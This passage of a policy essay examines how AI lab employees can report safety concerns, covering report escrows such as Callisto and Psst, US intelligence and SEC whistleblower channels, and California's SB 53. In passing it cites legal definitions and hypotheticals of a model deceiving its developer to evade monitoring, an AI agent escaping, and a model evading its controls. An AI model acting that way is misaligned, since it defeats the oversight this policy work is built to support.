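Ayres and Unkovic considered the same option and expected it to produce fewer investigations, because cautious depositors would delay everyone else's disclosures. As few as a dozen people may know a frontier lab's secrets, so a threshold of 50 would be useless, and two seems a sensible default.

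### Callisto's matching system

The nonprofit Callisto built the best-known escrow of this kind, for students who have survived sexual assault. By 2018 it was running at 13 universities with more than 100,000 students. According to early Callisto figures repeated by Arun and colleagues, survivors who visited the website were five times as likely to report as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. But visitors to such a site may already be more inclined to report, and the figures do not separate the effect of matching from that of having a clear form to fill in.

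The current version, Callisto Vault, has two separate parts. One is a private incident log, which West Virginia University describes as time-stamped. The other is a matching system, in which the survivor enters only the state where the assault happened, her contact details, and a unique identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media handle. If two entries match, a lawyer called a Legal Options Counselor contacts the survivors and explains their choices. According to We The Action's *Experienced Trauma-Informed Attorneys to Help Campus Survivors of Repeat Sex Offenders*, these lawyers are volunteers who spend about five hours on a case and do not represent anyone at a hearing. Callisto sends nothing to the authorities, so a survivor who wants formal action has to start it herself.

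By mid-2022, more than half a million students on 38 campuses had access to Callisto, according to its *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. Callisto opened the service to every American college in the autumn of 2023. Its *Our Impact* reports accounts in 49 states and some cases where three or more survivors named the same person. It gives no total for matches, so outsiders cannot tell how often a deposit leads to one.

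Callisto can match entries automatically because a phone number belongs to one person. A danger at an AI lab has no such identifier, so someone has to decide whether two differently worded reports describe the same danger.

### Psst's Safe for technology workers

Psst, a nonprofit founded in September 2024, offers an escrow to technology and government workers. Amber Scorah, one of its founders, wrote the commentary with Koch that criticised self-policing by AI companies. CJR (2025) reported that Psst began accepting submissions on the day of President Trump's second inauguration.

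A depositor describes her concern in Psst's online Safe and then, according to Psst, chooses one of three options:

- Psst's lawyers read the deposit immediately and advise her, whether or not it matches another.
- The deposit stays encrypted unless it matches another, in which case a lawyer contacts her.
- Nobody else reads the deposit, and she keeps it as a dated record for later.

Under the matching option, Psst's lawyers must hold a decryption key. Depositors can label their reports with the organisation, the department and the type of concern, and the lawyers compare these labels by hand. If two reports seem to match, a lawyer decrypts them to confirm the match and contacts each depositor separately. Neither depositor learns who the other is or what the other wrote. The lawyers don't share a depositor's information with anyone else unless that depositor agrees.

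Psst's home page gives a slightly different account, in which a depositor with a match can choose whether to have her information decrypted. The Safe's instructions are more specific, and depositors consent to them, so an employee has reason to assume that a lawyer may read her report before anyone asks her permission.

Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, including 55 deposits, according to *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Those who came forward included Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who later sued Meta over alleged security flaws. Psst co-founder Jennifer Gibson said that the matching system had found at least one match, but that most people wanted to talk to a lawyer straight away.

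So far, Psst has mostly worked as a legal advice service, which is valuable but provides little evidence that matching works. Fifty-five deposits from two huge sectors are too few to produce many matches. Ayres and Unkovic describe how much participation can matter in other escrows. In 2004, 773 Yale students secretly listed people they wanted to date, and the system found 856 mutual matches. A Nebraska scheme that let both sides of a lawsuit make secret settlement offers received 252 offers and settled one case.

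The labels used to match disclosures also need to be more specific. Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, by Harvard engineers who built prototypes for Psst, gives "AI safety" as an example of a label. Two employees of the same lab could both choose it even if one is worried about a biological weapons test and the other about stolen passwords. An escrow for lab employees might work better if it matched disclosures by the name of the model and the safety procedure that went wrong.

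### Other release conditions

An escrow does not have to wait for a second report. Archives hold politicians' papers until a certain date, and some software developers deposit their source code with a third party who gives it to a customer if the developer goes bankrupt. A lab employee could choose among several conditions:

| Release condition | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A second matching report | Several people know | The only witness waits forever |
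| A date | The employee wants to leave or sell her shares first | The danger arrives earlier |
| A public event, such as a launch | The event itself creates the danger | The lab renames the model or calls the launch a "preview" |
| A regulator's request | An investigation is already open | The regulator does not know that there is anything to request |
| The depositor's failure to check in | She fears pressure, illness or arrest | She loses her password and releases a secret by accident |

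A regulator's request is probably the safest of these release conditions for an employee who suspects a violation, because California's section 1102.5 would then protect her. The escrow holder could publish how many deposits it has about each large employer, so that regulators know there is something to request. Ayres and Unkovic support publishing such counts, but only on a fixed schedule and for large groups, because a small team's count could expose a depositor.

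The riskiest release condition is the author's failure to check in. Ayres and Unkovic describe a website that assumed its users had died, and sent their messages, unless they logged on to stop it. That may be acceptable for a letter to a relative, but a description of how an AI agent escaped could reach the wrong reader because its author missed a check-in while hiking. The holder should send several reminders before releasing the disclosure, and deliver it only to a regulator or lawyer.

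Depositors can also combine conditions. For example, a report can go to a lawyer after a match or on 1 March, whichever comes first, so it cannot stay in escrow indefinitely.

### Splitting trust among several holders

A single holder can read reports early, lose them or give in to pressure. Cryptographers have tried to reduce this risk with secret sharing, in which software splits the key that decrypts the reports into, say, five pieces, so that any three can rebuild it but two reveal nothing. If five organisations in different countries each hold a piece, a lab would have to hack or bribe three of them to get the key.

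Callisto developed a prototype that divides the work between two servers. The depositor's device and the first server together turn the accused person's identity into a code, without revealing the identity to that server. The same identity always produces the same code, so the second server can find matches by looking for duplicates. Arun and colleagues, who proposed a rival design, point out that the first server can identify the depositor, so someone who broke into it soon after an incident could guess what the deposit was about. They add that an attacker can obtain the code for a particular person and, by breaking into the second server, count the reports about them.

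WhoToo, another design, divides trust among several parties, who jointly compare reports without any of them seeing the contents. According to Arun and colleagues, everyone has to accept the same threshold, and each new report takes longer to process as the collection grows. The delay would hardly matter for an AI lab escrow with a few dozen reports.

In Secure Allegation Escrows (SAE), a system by Arun and colleagues, users prove their identity when they register. Ideally, they do this when they join the company, so that registering does not look suspicious. When a user later deposits a report, the escrow holders can confirm that she is registered but cannot tell who she is. Once enough reports match, a majority of the holders can together recover the depositors' names and reports for a designated authority. The holders also file fake reports at random times to hide when real ones arrive.

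SAE still requires trust in a majority of the holders and in whoever checks identities. Arun and colleagues suggest that the employer could do the checking, but lab staff would probably prefer an outside body. The holders sometimes learn that two reports match before either reaches its threshold. Depositors also have to hide their internet addresses themselves.

Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* calls the Harvard engineers' version the Rendezvous Protocol. It encrypts each report so that only the chosen recipient can read it, then splits the encrypted text into fragments held on independent servers. When enough reports about the same company and issue have arrived, the servers send their fragments to the recipient. Dishonest servers could not read a report on their own, but they could release it early to a recipient who wanted to look. The engineers also explored running the matching inside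 secure hardware, a part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. Users then have to trust the chip maker, and some of these products have had security flaws.

In its funding proposal, *Re-inventing Whistleblowing as Collective Action*, Psst planned a new version of the Safe, with better matching, for early 2025. Psst has since advertised on its *About Us* page for an engineer to build the next version with secure hardware, and the Safe's instructions still describe matching by hand.

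### Is a deposit already a disclosure?

Confidentiality agreements usually forbid disclosure to anyone outside the company, including an escrow holder. The employee can argue that nobody learns anything from a sealed report, just as with a letter in her desk. This argument is strongest if the holder has no key and she can withdraw the report at any time.

It is weaker if the report will go out without any further decision from her. Ayres and Unkovic lean towards barring withdrawals for a year or two, so that people do not make deposits merely to see whether they match. Under that rule, a lab could argue that the employee disclosed its secrets on the day she gave up control of them. Some agreements also forbid staff to put confidential information on outside systems, and she would breach such a term even if nobody read the report. The label may disclose something by itself, since Psst's lawyers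 can see it from the start. No court appears to have decided whether an encrypted deposit counts as a disclosure.

### A lawyer, a regulator or a nonprofit as holder

A lawyer is probably the safest holder for most employees. Attorney-client privilege generally lets a client and her lawyer refuse to reveal what they said in confidence to get or give legal advice, even under subpoena. The trade secret immunity also covers what she tells a lawyer in confidence about a suspected violation.

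Privilege depends on why the client made the communication, so Psst has people who choose to be contacted confirm that their "intent is to seek legal advice". The private storage option does not include this confirmation, and a dated record that no lawyer sees may be no more privileged than a diary. Courts also tend to deny privilege to information that a client gives her lawyer to pass on to others. An escrow that automatically forwarded matched reports to a regulator would therefore have a weaker claim to privilege than Psst, which offers each depositor advice first.

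A lawyer owes loyalty to each client, and matched depositors' interests may conflict. One may want to go to the press while the other wants to keep her job, or one may have approved the launch that the other is complaining about. Ayres and Unkovic would avoid such conflicts by having the holder promise only to act in good faith under a contract. A law firm cannot limit its duties as easily, so it may have to send one depositor to another lawyer.

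A regulator would be an awkward choice to hold escrowed reports, because it could hardly justify leaving a report about a dangerous model sealed until a second report arrived. Ayres and Unkovic describe a similar problem at American universities, which had a legal duty to deal with harassment they reasonably should have known about. Some universities might avoid running an escrow for fear that a court would hold them responsible for the sealed reports. A lab running its own escrow would have the same worry, and its staff would have little reason to trust it. An outside holder with no contract with the lab avoids both problems.

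A nonprofit without lawyers can be independent and quick, but it generally has no privilege to protect its files. Boston College promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that it would keep their recorded interviews sealed until they died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed some of the recordings on behalf of British authorities investigating a 1972 murder. A federal appeals court upheld the subpoenas but later reduced the number of interviews the college had to provide to 11. A holder without the key can hand over only encrypted text, but a court that knew who the employee was could still order her to produce her own copy.

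### Documents and notes from memory

Copying files is usually riskier than describing them. The lab's systems may log the copying, and the lab can sue over it or dismiss the employee even if nobody opens the escrow. The Supreme Court held in *Fisher v. United States* (1976) that attorney-client privilege does not protect an existing document that a client gives her lawyer if a court could have demanded it from her. Hush Line's *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, a contact page for Psst's legal director on the platform that the Safe uses, advises people not to take confidential information from work before they talk to a lawyer.

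Notes that an employee writes at home from memory leave no trace on the lab's systems, but they are still confidential if the facts in them are. In 1999 Washington State's supreme court held that a customer list remained a trade secret even though former employees had only memorised it. Notes are also weaker evidence than the lab's own documents, because the lab can say that the employee misremembered.

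For a first deposit, an employee could record what happened, when, who knew, and where the lab keeps the records that would prove it, so that an overseer with legal powers could demand the originals. The employee would leave out the model's test answers, security details and anything else that could do harm if it leaked. If she only wants to prove when she wrote her notes, she can keep the file and deposit its cryptographic hash, which reveals nothing about the contents.

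### How people could game an escrow

A lab could ask a loyal employee to make a deposit about the skipped test. If a lawyer then calls him about a match, the lab knows somebody else has reported it. Arun and colleagues think every escrow of this kind is vulnerable to such probes. A higher threshold does not help much, because the lab can plant more deposits.

SAE tries to deter probes by revealing every matched depositor's name to the authority, on the theory that people who file false reports fear exposure. But a lab could plant a true report, since it knows it skipped the test. The holder could check how each depositor learned of the problem before telling anyone about a match. It could also contact some unmatched depositors at random, so that being contacted would be weaker evidence of a match.

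An employee might pose as two people to get past the threshold. One of the Harvard prototypes would let Psst confirm that a depositor has recently used a company's network, without learning her name. That keeps out most outsiders, but it does not show that two depositors are different people. Another prototype checks a signature that the company's mail server adds when the employee emails herself a computer-generated grocery list. This ties a deposit to a work address, though a lab that knew the method could search its outgoing mail for such lists. Under Psst's current system, a lawyer who talks to both supposed depositors would probably notice that they were the same person.

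Several employees could also agree on a false story. Ayres and Unkovic suggest checking whether matched depositors could have met, for example by finding out whether they attended the university in different years. That test fails at a lab, where honest witnesses often share an office and may have encouraged each other to come forward. Investigators should give less weight to the number of reports than to details they can check against the lab's logs.

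The holder's staff could leak a report, or a hacker could steal it. Sharing keys among several holders makes this harder, but the employee may give herself away before her report reaches them. Psst warns people not to use a work computer, a work network or a personal phone with the employer's software on it, because the employer may log their visit to the site.

Some dangers are too urgent to wait for a match. Ayres and Unkovic would let a depositor convert her report into an ordinary complaint at any time, and any escrow for lab staff should allow this. When the lab announces a launch date, the holder could also ask unmatched depositors whether they still want to wait. Psst aims, but does not promise, to respond within three business days to people who ask for help through its *Safe*. An engineer who thinks a model will hurt people next week should skip the matching option and ask for a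 lawyer immediately.

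## Official recipients in intelligence and financial regulation

An engineer who cannot wait for an escrow to find a match needs a designated recipient who is allowed to read her report immediately. This recipient is outside her employer and can act on the secret, which is not disclosed to the public.

Two American systems have used designated recipients long enough for their weaknesses to be known. Intelligence staff can take classified information to Congress through an inspector general, and anyone can report suspected securities fraud to the SEC.

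### The 1998 procedure for intelligence staff

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 excludes employees of intelligence agencies, and those who give classified information to a newspaper may go to prison. In 1998 Congress decided that its intelligence committees might be missing information they needed because these employees stayed silent, so it passed the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act.

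The Act covers an "urgent concern". This can be a serious problem, abuse or violation of law in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern. A disagreement about policy does not count. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, sets out the procedure:

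1. The employee or contractor takes the complaint to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct in the agencies.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and, if it does, to send it to the head of the agency with the supporting material.
3. The agency head has 7 days to pass it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, and may add comments.
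4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. The employee must first give notice and follow the agency head's directions on protecting classified material.

A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within three weeks. An agency head with a conflict of interest must return the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it through a more senior official. The inspector general must tell the employee about any action on the complaint within three days. Courts can't review officials' actions under the procedure.

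Despite its name, the Act did not protect anyone from retaliation. President Obama added some protection by directive in 2012, and Congress put it into law in 2014 but did not cover contractors until 2018. Edward Snowden, a contractor, said he leaked documents to the press in 2013 partly because the official channels did not protect people like him.

### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

In August 2019 a member of the intelligence community complained that President Trump, in a phone call on 25 July, had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden and his son. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for all the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent within the 14 days he was allowed. Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the agencies, then had a week to send it to Congress.

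Maguire first asked the White House's lawyers, who replied that executive privilege, the president's power to keep some communications from Congress, covered much of the complaint. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also concluded, in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), that the call was not part of an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority, so the complaint was not an urgent concern and Maguire had no duty to pass it on.

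Atkinson could not overrule this advice, but another part of the law required him to tell the committees about any unresolved dispute with the DNI. In early September the committees learned that a complaint existed, but not what it contained. Maguire sent them the complaint on 25 September, about three weeks late, after the White House had released its record of the call. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

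The legal opinion had some basis, since the law did require a link to an intelligence activity. When inspectors general objected, the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) answered that the opinion had not changed anyone's protection from retaliation. But that protection does little for a whistleblower whose complaint goes no further, and a law review article, *Interfering with the Watchman* (2020), argues that the opinion undermined the whole disclosure process. Atkinson also pointed out that earlier DNIs had forwarded even complaints that were not urgent.

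Congress amended the law twice in 2022. Inspectors general now have "sole authority" to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, and the matter no longer has to fall within the DNI's responsibility. A complaint must still concern an intelligence activity, so lawyers could still dispute whether a similar phone call qualifies, but the inspector general would decide. Neither amendment limits executive privilege.

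### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The next public failure involved the direct route to Congress. In May 2025 an intelligence employee completed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. The complaint alleged that the distribution of a highly classified report had been "restricted for political purposes" and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime. Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided in early June that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not tell whether they were credible.

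The employee asked to go to the committees directly, which required security directions from Gabbard, the subject of the complaint. The inspector general's office requested these directions at least monthly, according to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026). In December, Gabbard told Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, that she had been unaware of the issue. The Associated Press (2026) reported that her office blamed the delay on the complaint's many classified details and a government shutdown.

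In February 2026, more than eight months after the employee completed the complaint, eight senior members of Congress read a redacted copy. Gabbard had given final approval for its delivery, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. The employee still had no directions for meeting the committees, and Gabbard's general counsel argued that the law set no deadline for providing them. In Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), the employee's lawyers quote this argument and concede that it might be technically correct, but say no reasonable person would think the wait could be open-ended.

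The complaint may have been weak. Johnson received new evidence on 9 June 2025 and found that the first allegation did not appear credible. Fox wrote that he would probably not have considered the complaint urgent, and the Republican chairs of both committees agreed that it was not credible, CBS News reported. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said he could not judge because of the redactions. Gabbard's office also withheld the underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). But the direct route exists for complaints that an inspector general does not find credible, and Congress cannot check the inspector general's judgment if the accused official can hold those complaints up indefinitely.

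A Senate bill would require inspectors general to provide security directions within seven days, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The deadline would help most if the inspectors general could write the directions themselves instead of waiting for the Director of National Intelligence.

### The SEC's whistleblower office

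Congress set up the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. An employee sends her tip straight to the agency, and her employer has no part in the process. The 21F-17 cases showed that a company may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop her.

The SEC generally may not reveal information that could identify a whistleblower, though it may have to if a defendant is entitled to see the evidence. A whistleblower can stay anonymous even to the SEC and still claim an award if a lawyer submits the tip, but she must identify herself before the agency pays. These lawyers often work for a share of the award, so they have a reason to turn away people with weak evidence.

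If her information leads to a case with penalties over $1 million, she is entitled to 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC collects. The table combines figures from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All tips | about 24,980 | about 27,000 |
| Tips from the same two people | over 14,000 | about 12,000 |
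| Tips from everyone else | under 11,000 | about 15,000 |
| Awards | over $255 million to 47 people | over $60 million to 48 people |

A single award of about $98 million explains part of the drop in awards. Advocates quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* warn that people will stop coming forward if the SEC keeps denying awards. That had not happened by the end of fiscal year 2025, and tips from everyone except the two prolific senders had risen by more than a third. But potential whistleblowers may take a while to notice that awards have become rarer.

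Whistleblowers can wait years for their money, and a lab employee who loses her job needs it much sooner. The SEC has to investigate, win or settle the case, and collect the penalty before it pays. In the 2025 fiscal year it paid out $170 million, nearly three times what it awarded, so most of the money must have been for awards from earlier years. One whistleblower substantially advanced an investigation but received no payment with the award because the SEC had not yet collected anything.

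It is harder to tell how much fraud the programme uncovers or prevents. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, credit it with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, but the SEC might have discovered some of those violations anyway. A 2010 study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales offers better evidence that rewards matter. In their sample, employees exposed 41 percent of corporate frauds in health care, where a separate law rewards people for reporting fraud against the government, but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

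### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker wanted to find out what an office for AI whistleblowers would need to offer. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews, news reports and academic work to record 58 facts about the whistleblower, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards.

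Half of the whistleblowers (15 of 30) first reported to someone inside their organisation. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone outside the organisation. At least 87 percent seemed to have moral reasons, a third held a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and four people received death threats. At least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

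Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI office:

- It should pay whistleblowers a large share of the penalty, perhaps more than the SEC's 30 percent, because lab staff may be giving up very lucrative careers.
- Penalties should be high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.
- The law should forbid retaliation, and people who face violent threats should get witness protection.
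- The office should accept anonymous tips and have strong cybersecurity.
- It needs enough staff and money to sort through tips properly.
- It should advertise itself, earn trust through public endorsements, and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

The advice about retaliation and trust follows fairly directly from the cases. The argument for rewards relies mostly on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them.

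Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, favours famous cases and includes only people whose reports succeeded. It cannot show why some employees speak up and others stay silent. It probably also understates how often people report internally first, because employees whose managers quietly fix the problem rarely become famous. Only 13 percent of the sample sought anonymity, but people who successfully stay anonymous are less likely to appear in such a sample. Half of the sample started internally, but even if the 30 cases had been chosen at random, the margin of error would run from roughly a third to two thirds.

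### Designing a recipient for AI labs

The 2019 complaint stalled with a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) who served the person accused, and the 2025 complaint stalled with a DNI who was the person accused. An SEC tip avoids this problem because it doesn't pass through the company. A lab employee's report should likewise go straight to the recipient, without approval from the lab's lawyers or chief executive. The lab could still comment afterwards, as agency heads may under the 1998 Act, if the recipient can share the allegation without exposing the employee.

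Every step needs a deadline, and the law should specify what happens if an official misses it. Maguire had a seven-day deadline in 2019 and let it pass on legal advice. A better rule would let the employee go directly to the next recipient on the eighth day. An official who receives AI safety concerns would also need a faster procedure for imminent dangers, since three weeks is too long if a lab plans to launch a model within days.

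**Security.** Lawyers for the employee who complained about Gabbard say the employee first submitted a single page that deliberately left out the most secret material, then supplied evidence when investigators asked for it. Gabbard's general counsel disputed this and blamed the employee for putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form. Either way, it makes sense to split a report in two. A lab employee could first say only what happened and where the lab keeps the records, and staff with suitable clearance could then collect them.

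**Technical competence.** The SEC's annual report describes whistleblowers who explained complicated transactions to its investigators and told them which documents to request. A lab employee could do the same, but the recipient should not depend on her entirely, because she may have misunderstood a test or lost her access. The recipient needs its own staff who can read evaluation results and judge whether a safeguard works. Since few people have this expertise and many of them have worked for a lab, the recipient would have to check them for conflicts of interest.

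**A duty to reply.** Inspectors general must tell complainants what they do with a complaint, but the employee's lawyers say nobody told their client about Johnson's second finding for eight months. An official recipient for AI concerns could at least confirm that it has read a report, ask any questions and say when it closes the matter, without revealing what its investigators found. An employee who hears nothing may reasonably conclude that nobody is acting and go to the press.

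A reward set as a percentage of the penalty is worth nothing if the lab has broken no law, and little if an early report prevents the violation. An AI office that wants warnings about lawful but dangerous conduct would need to pay for useful information whether or not it leads to a penalty. A fund that covered legal fees and lost wages would also help people well before an SEC-style award could reach them.

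### How people game official channels

A narrow definition can keep a report out of the channel, as the Justice Department's opinion did in 2019. A lab's lawyers could argue that a rule about "deployed" models does not cover a model used only by the lab's staff. The recipient should decide what falls within its remit, and the law should protect an employee who reasonably thought her report qualified, so that she does not have to win a legal argument before she can safely tell anyone.

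Officials may also try to control the recipient that oversees them. The Washington Post found that in May 2025 Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office while he still reported to her. Lynch (2025), a Democratic congressman, asked the office what Kirk did there and whether he had any role in its investigations. Gabbard's press secretary said Kirk had found evidence that the office itself was politicised. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general. The government also revoked the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer in the Gabbard case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Appeals Revival of Whistleblower Lawyer’s Clearance* (2026), a judge restored it in December 2025 in a ruling that referred to "the government's retribution", and the administration appealed.

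A lab could exert similar influence by hiring a regulator's best staff or lobbying for a friendly director. Sending each report to two recipients who answer to different people makes this harder. The intelligence committees have members from both parties, so a chair who wants to ignore a complaint can't easily hide it from the other party.

Weak tips can overwhelm a recipient even if nobody intends it. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people sort tips at the SEC. At the 2025 rate, each would have 540 to 900 tips a year. The SEC can ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, but that does not deter someone who sends thousands of tips without claiming an award. AI tools can now write plausible complaints in bulk, so a lab, or anyone with a grudge against one, could easily bury a real warning. A body that receives tips about AI labs could read those from verified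 lab employees first, perhaps using a tool like Psst's prototype for confirming that an anonymous person works at a company. It should still read the others, since contractors and outside researchers sometimes notice problems too.

Percentage rewards can also tempt people to wait while the wrongdoing and the penalty grow. The SEC may reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in the 2025 fiscal year, but it can't go below 10 percent. Suppose an employee could report a fraud now and receive 30 percent of a $10 million penalty, or $3 million. If she waits until the penalty would be $40 million and the SEC cuts her share to 10 percent, she gets $4 million. Even with that cut, she earns more by waiting if the penalty more than triples, as long as nobody else reports the fraud first.

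An AI office could remove this temptation by paying a fixed sum, reduced for each month of delay. It would then have to decide how to treat someone who put her report in escrow and waited for a matching one. Her time-stamped deposit would prove that she had told the truth from the beginning, but also that she had known about the danger for months.

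## Who may receive an AI safety concern today

Since January 2026, some AI lab employees in California have been able to report a danger to a government official even if nobody has broken the law. Elsewhere, what an employee may report and to whom depends mostly on where she works.

An example shows how much the rules differ. An evaluator tests whether a new model can help someone fix a failed step in making a biological weapon, and the model succeeds in 15 percent of attempts. The lab's threshold for a dangerous ability is 50 percent, so it announces that the model is below the threshold. The evaluator objects that a user can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes ten has about an 80 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.85^10). Her managers honestly think the average success rate per attempt is the right measure. She believes the lab has misreported the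 test, but not that it has broken any law.

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It gives special protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model theft that leads to harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

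The evaluator almost certainly qualifies, but other employees can be less sure. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a court could read the definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks.

A covered employee may report either of two things, if she has reasonable cause to believe it:

- A catastrophic risk makes the company's work a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.
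- The company has broken SB 53's own rules, for example by failing to follow its published safety framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

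The law sets a minimum size for the disaster but no minimum probability, so a small chance of an epidemic could count, while the near certainty of 40 deaths would not. LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because they cannot tell whether a new kind of risk meets the threshold. It also says that hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not count, and that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count, however much damage it does.

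The employee may report to California's attorney general, a "federal authority", someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI thinks the term may not include members of Congress. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from the labs, is not on the list. Any employee can still report a suspected violation of law to that office under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law.

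The evaluator could tell the attorney general that the model poses a specific and substantial danger. The lab's lawyers would probably answer that fixing one step falls far short of making a weapon that could hurt more than 50 people. She does not have to be right about the danger, but she needs reasons that another specialist would take seriously.

She may also have a suspected violation after all. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances, so her managers' honesty alone does not excuse them. If she has good grounds to think that no competent tester would publish only the average, she can report the announcement itself. The law also helps the employee Bullock and Arnold imagined in 2025, whose lab knowingly misrepresented its test results. That is now a violation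 if the statement is material and concerns a catastrophic risk.

The evaluator would be worse off if the test had been too poor to show whether the model was dangerous. She would know only that the lab's evidence was bad, and it is hard to call a danger "specific" when nobody has measured it.

### Contracts, anonymous reports and remedies

SB 53 forbids a developer from making or enforcing a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making these reports, or retaliating against the employee for making them. These protections cover only reports to the recipients on the law's list and reports that section 1102.5 already protects, and neither category includes reports to journalists. Two whistleblower lawyers write in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the law also bans confidentiality agreements that stop employees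 from speaking publicly, but its text does not go that far.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and the actions taken in response to the report. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

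An employee can use this internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that someone who has only good faith could lose her anonymity and then her job, with no claim under SB 53. The law also does not expressly forbid companies from trying to find out who reported. The evaluator's report would be easy to trace if only a few people knew how the lab had scored the test.

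Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. That list does not include the risk of exposing the employee. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary of the reports, without names. The summary should give the first official evidence of how much employees use the law.

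If a lab retaliates, the employee gets much the same help in court as under section 1102.5, including temporary orders, a heavy burden of proof on the employer and lawyers' fees if she wins. Lawyers disagree about what else she can recover. Two lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government complain that SB 53 does not explicitly allow compensation for lost income or emotional distress, while LawAI expects a successful employee to receive damages. The civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the transparency rules.

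Protecting an employee who reports a concern does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. In the evaluator's case, the attorney general might read her report, agree with her about the scoring and still have no power to delay the launch.

### How late amendments narrowed the law

An earlier version of the bill protected any employee who reported a critical risk, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Under the final text, only covered employees are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, other late changes removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

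In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported on critics who thought these amendments had weakened the bill too much. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the protection of reports of illegal conduct, because Section 1102.5 protects every employee who reports a violation, and SB 53 created many new duties that a lab can violate. LawAI considers this SB 53's main achievement.

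The criticism is fairer when the danger breaks no law. An engineer outside the safety team may discover that a model can evade its controls, but she cannot be sure that SB 53 covers her. Restricting protection to people who work on these risks may bring better-informed reports, but that does not justify leaving out contractors, because labs often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses or to run safety tests. If the evaluator worked for an outside testing company, she would know just as much and have no protection under SB 53.

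### New York's broader standard

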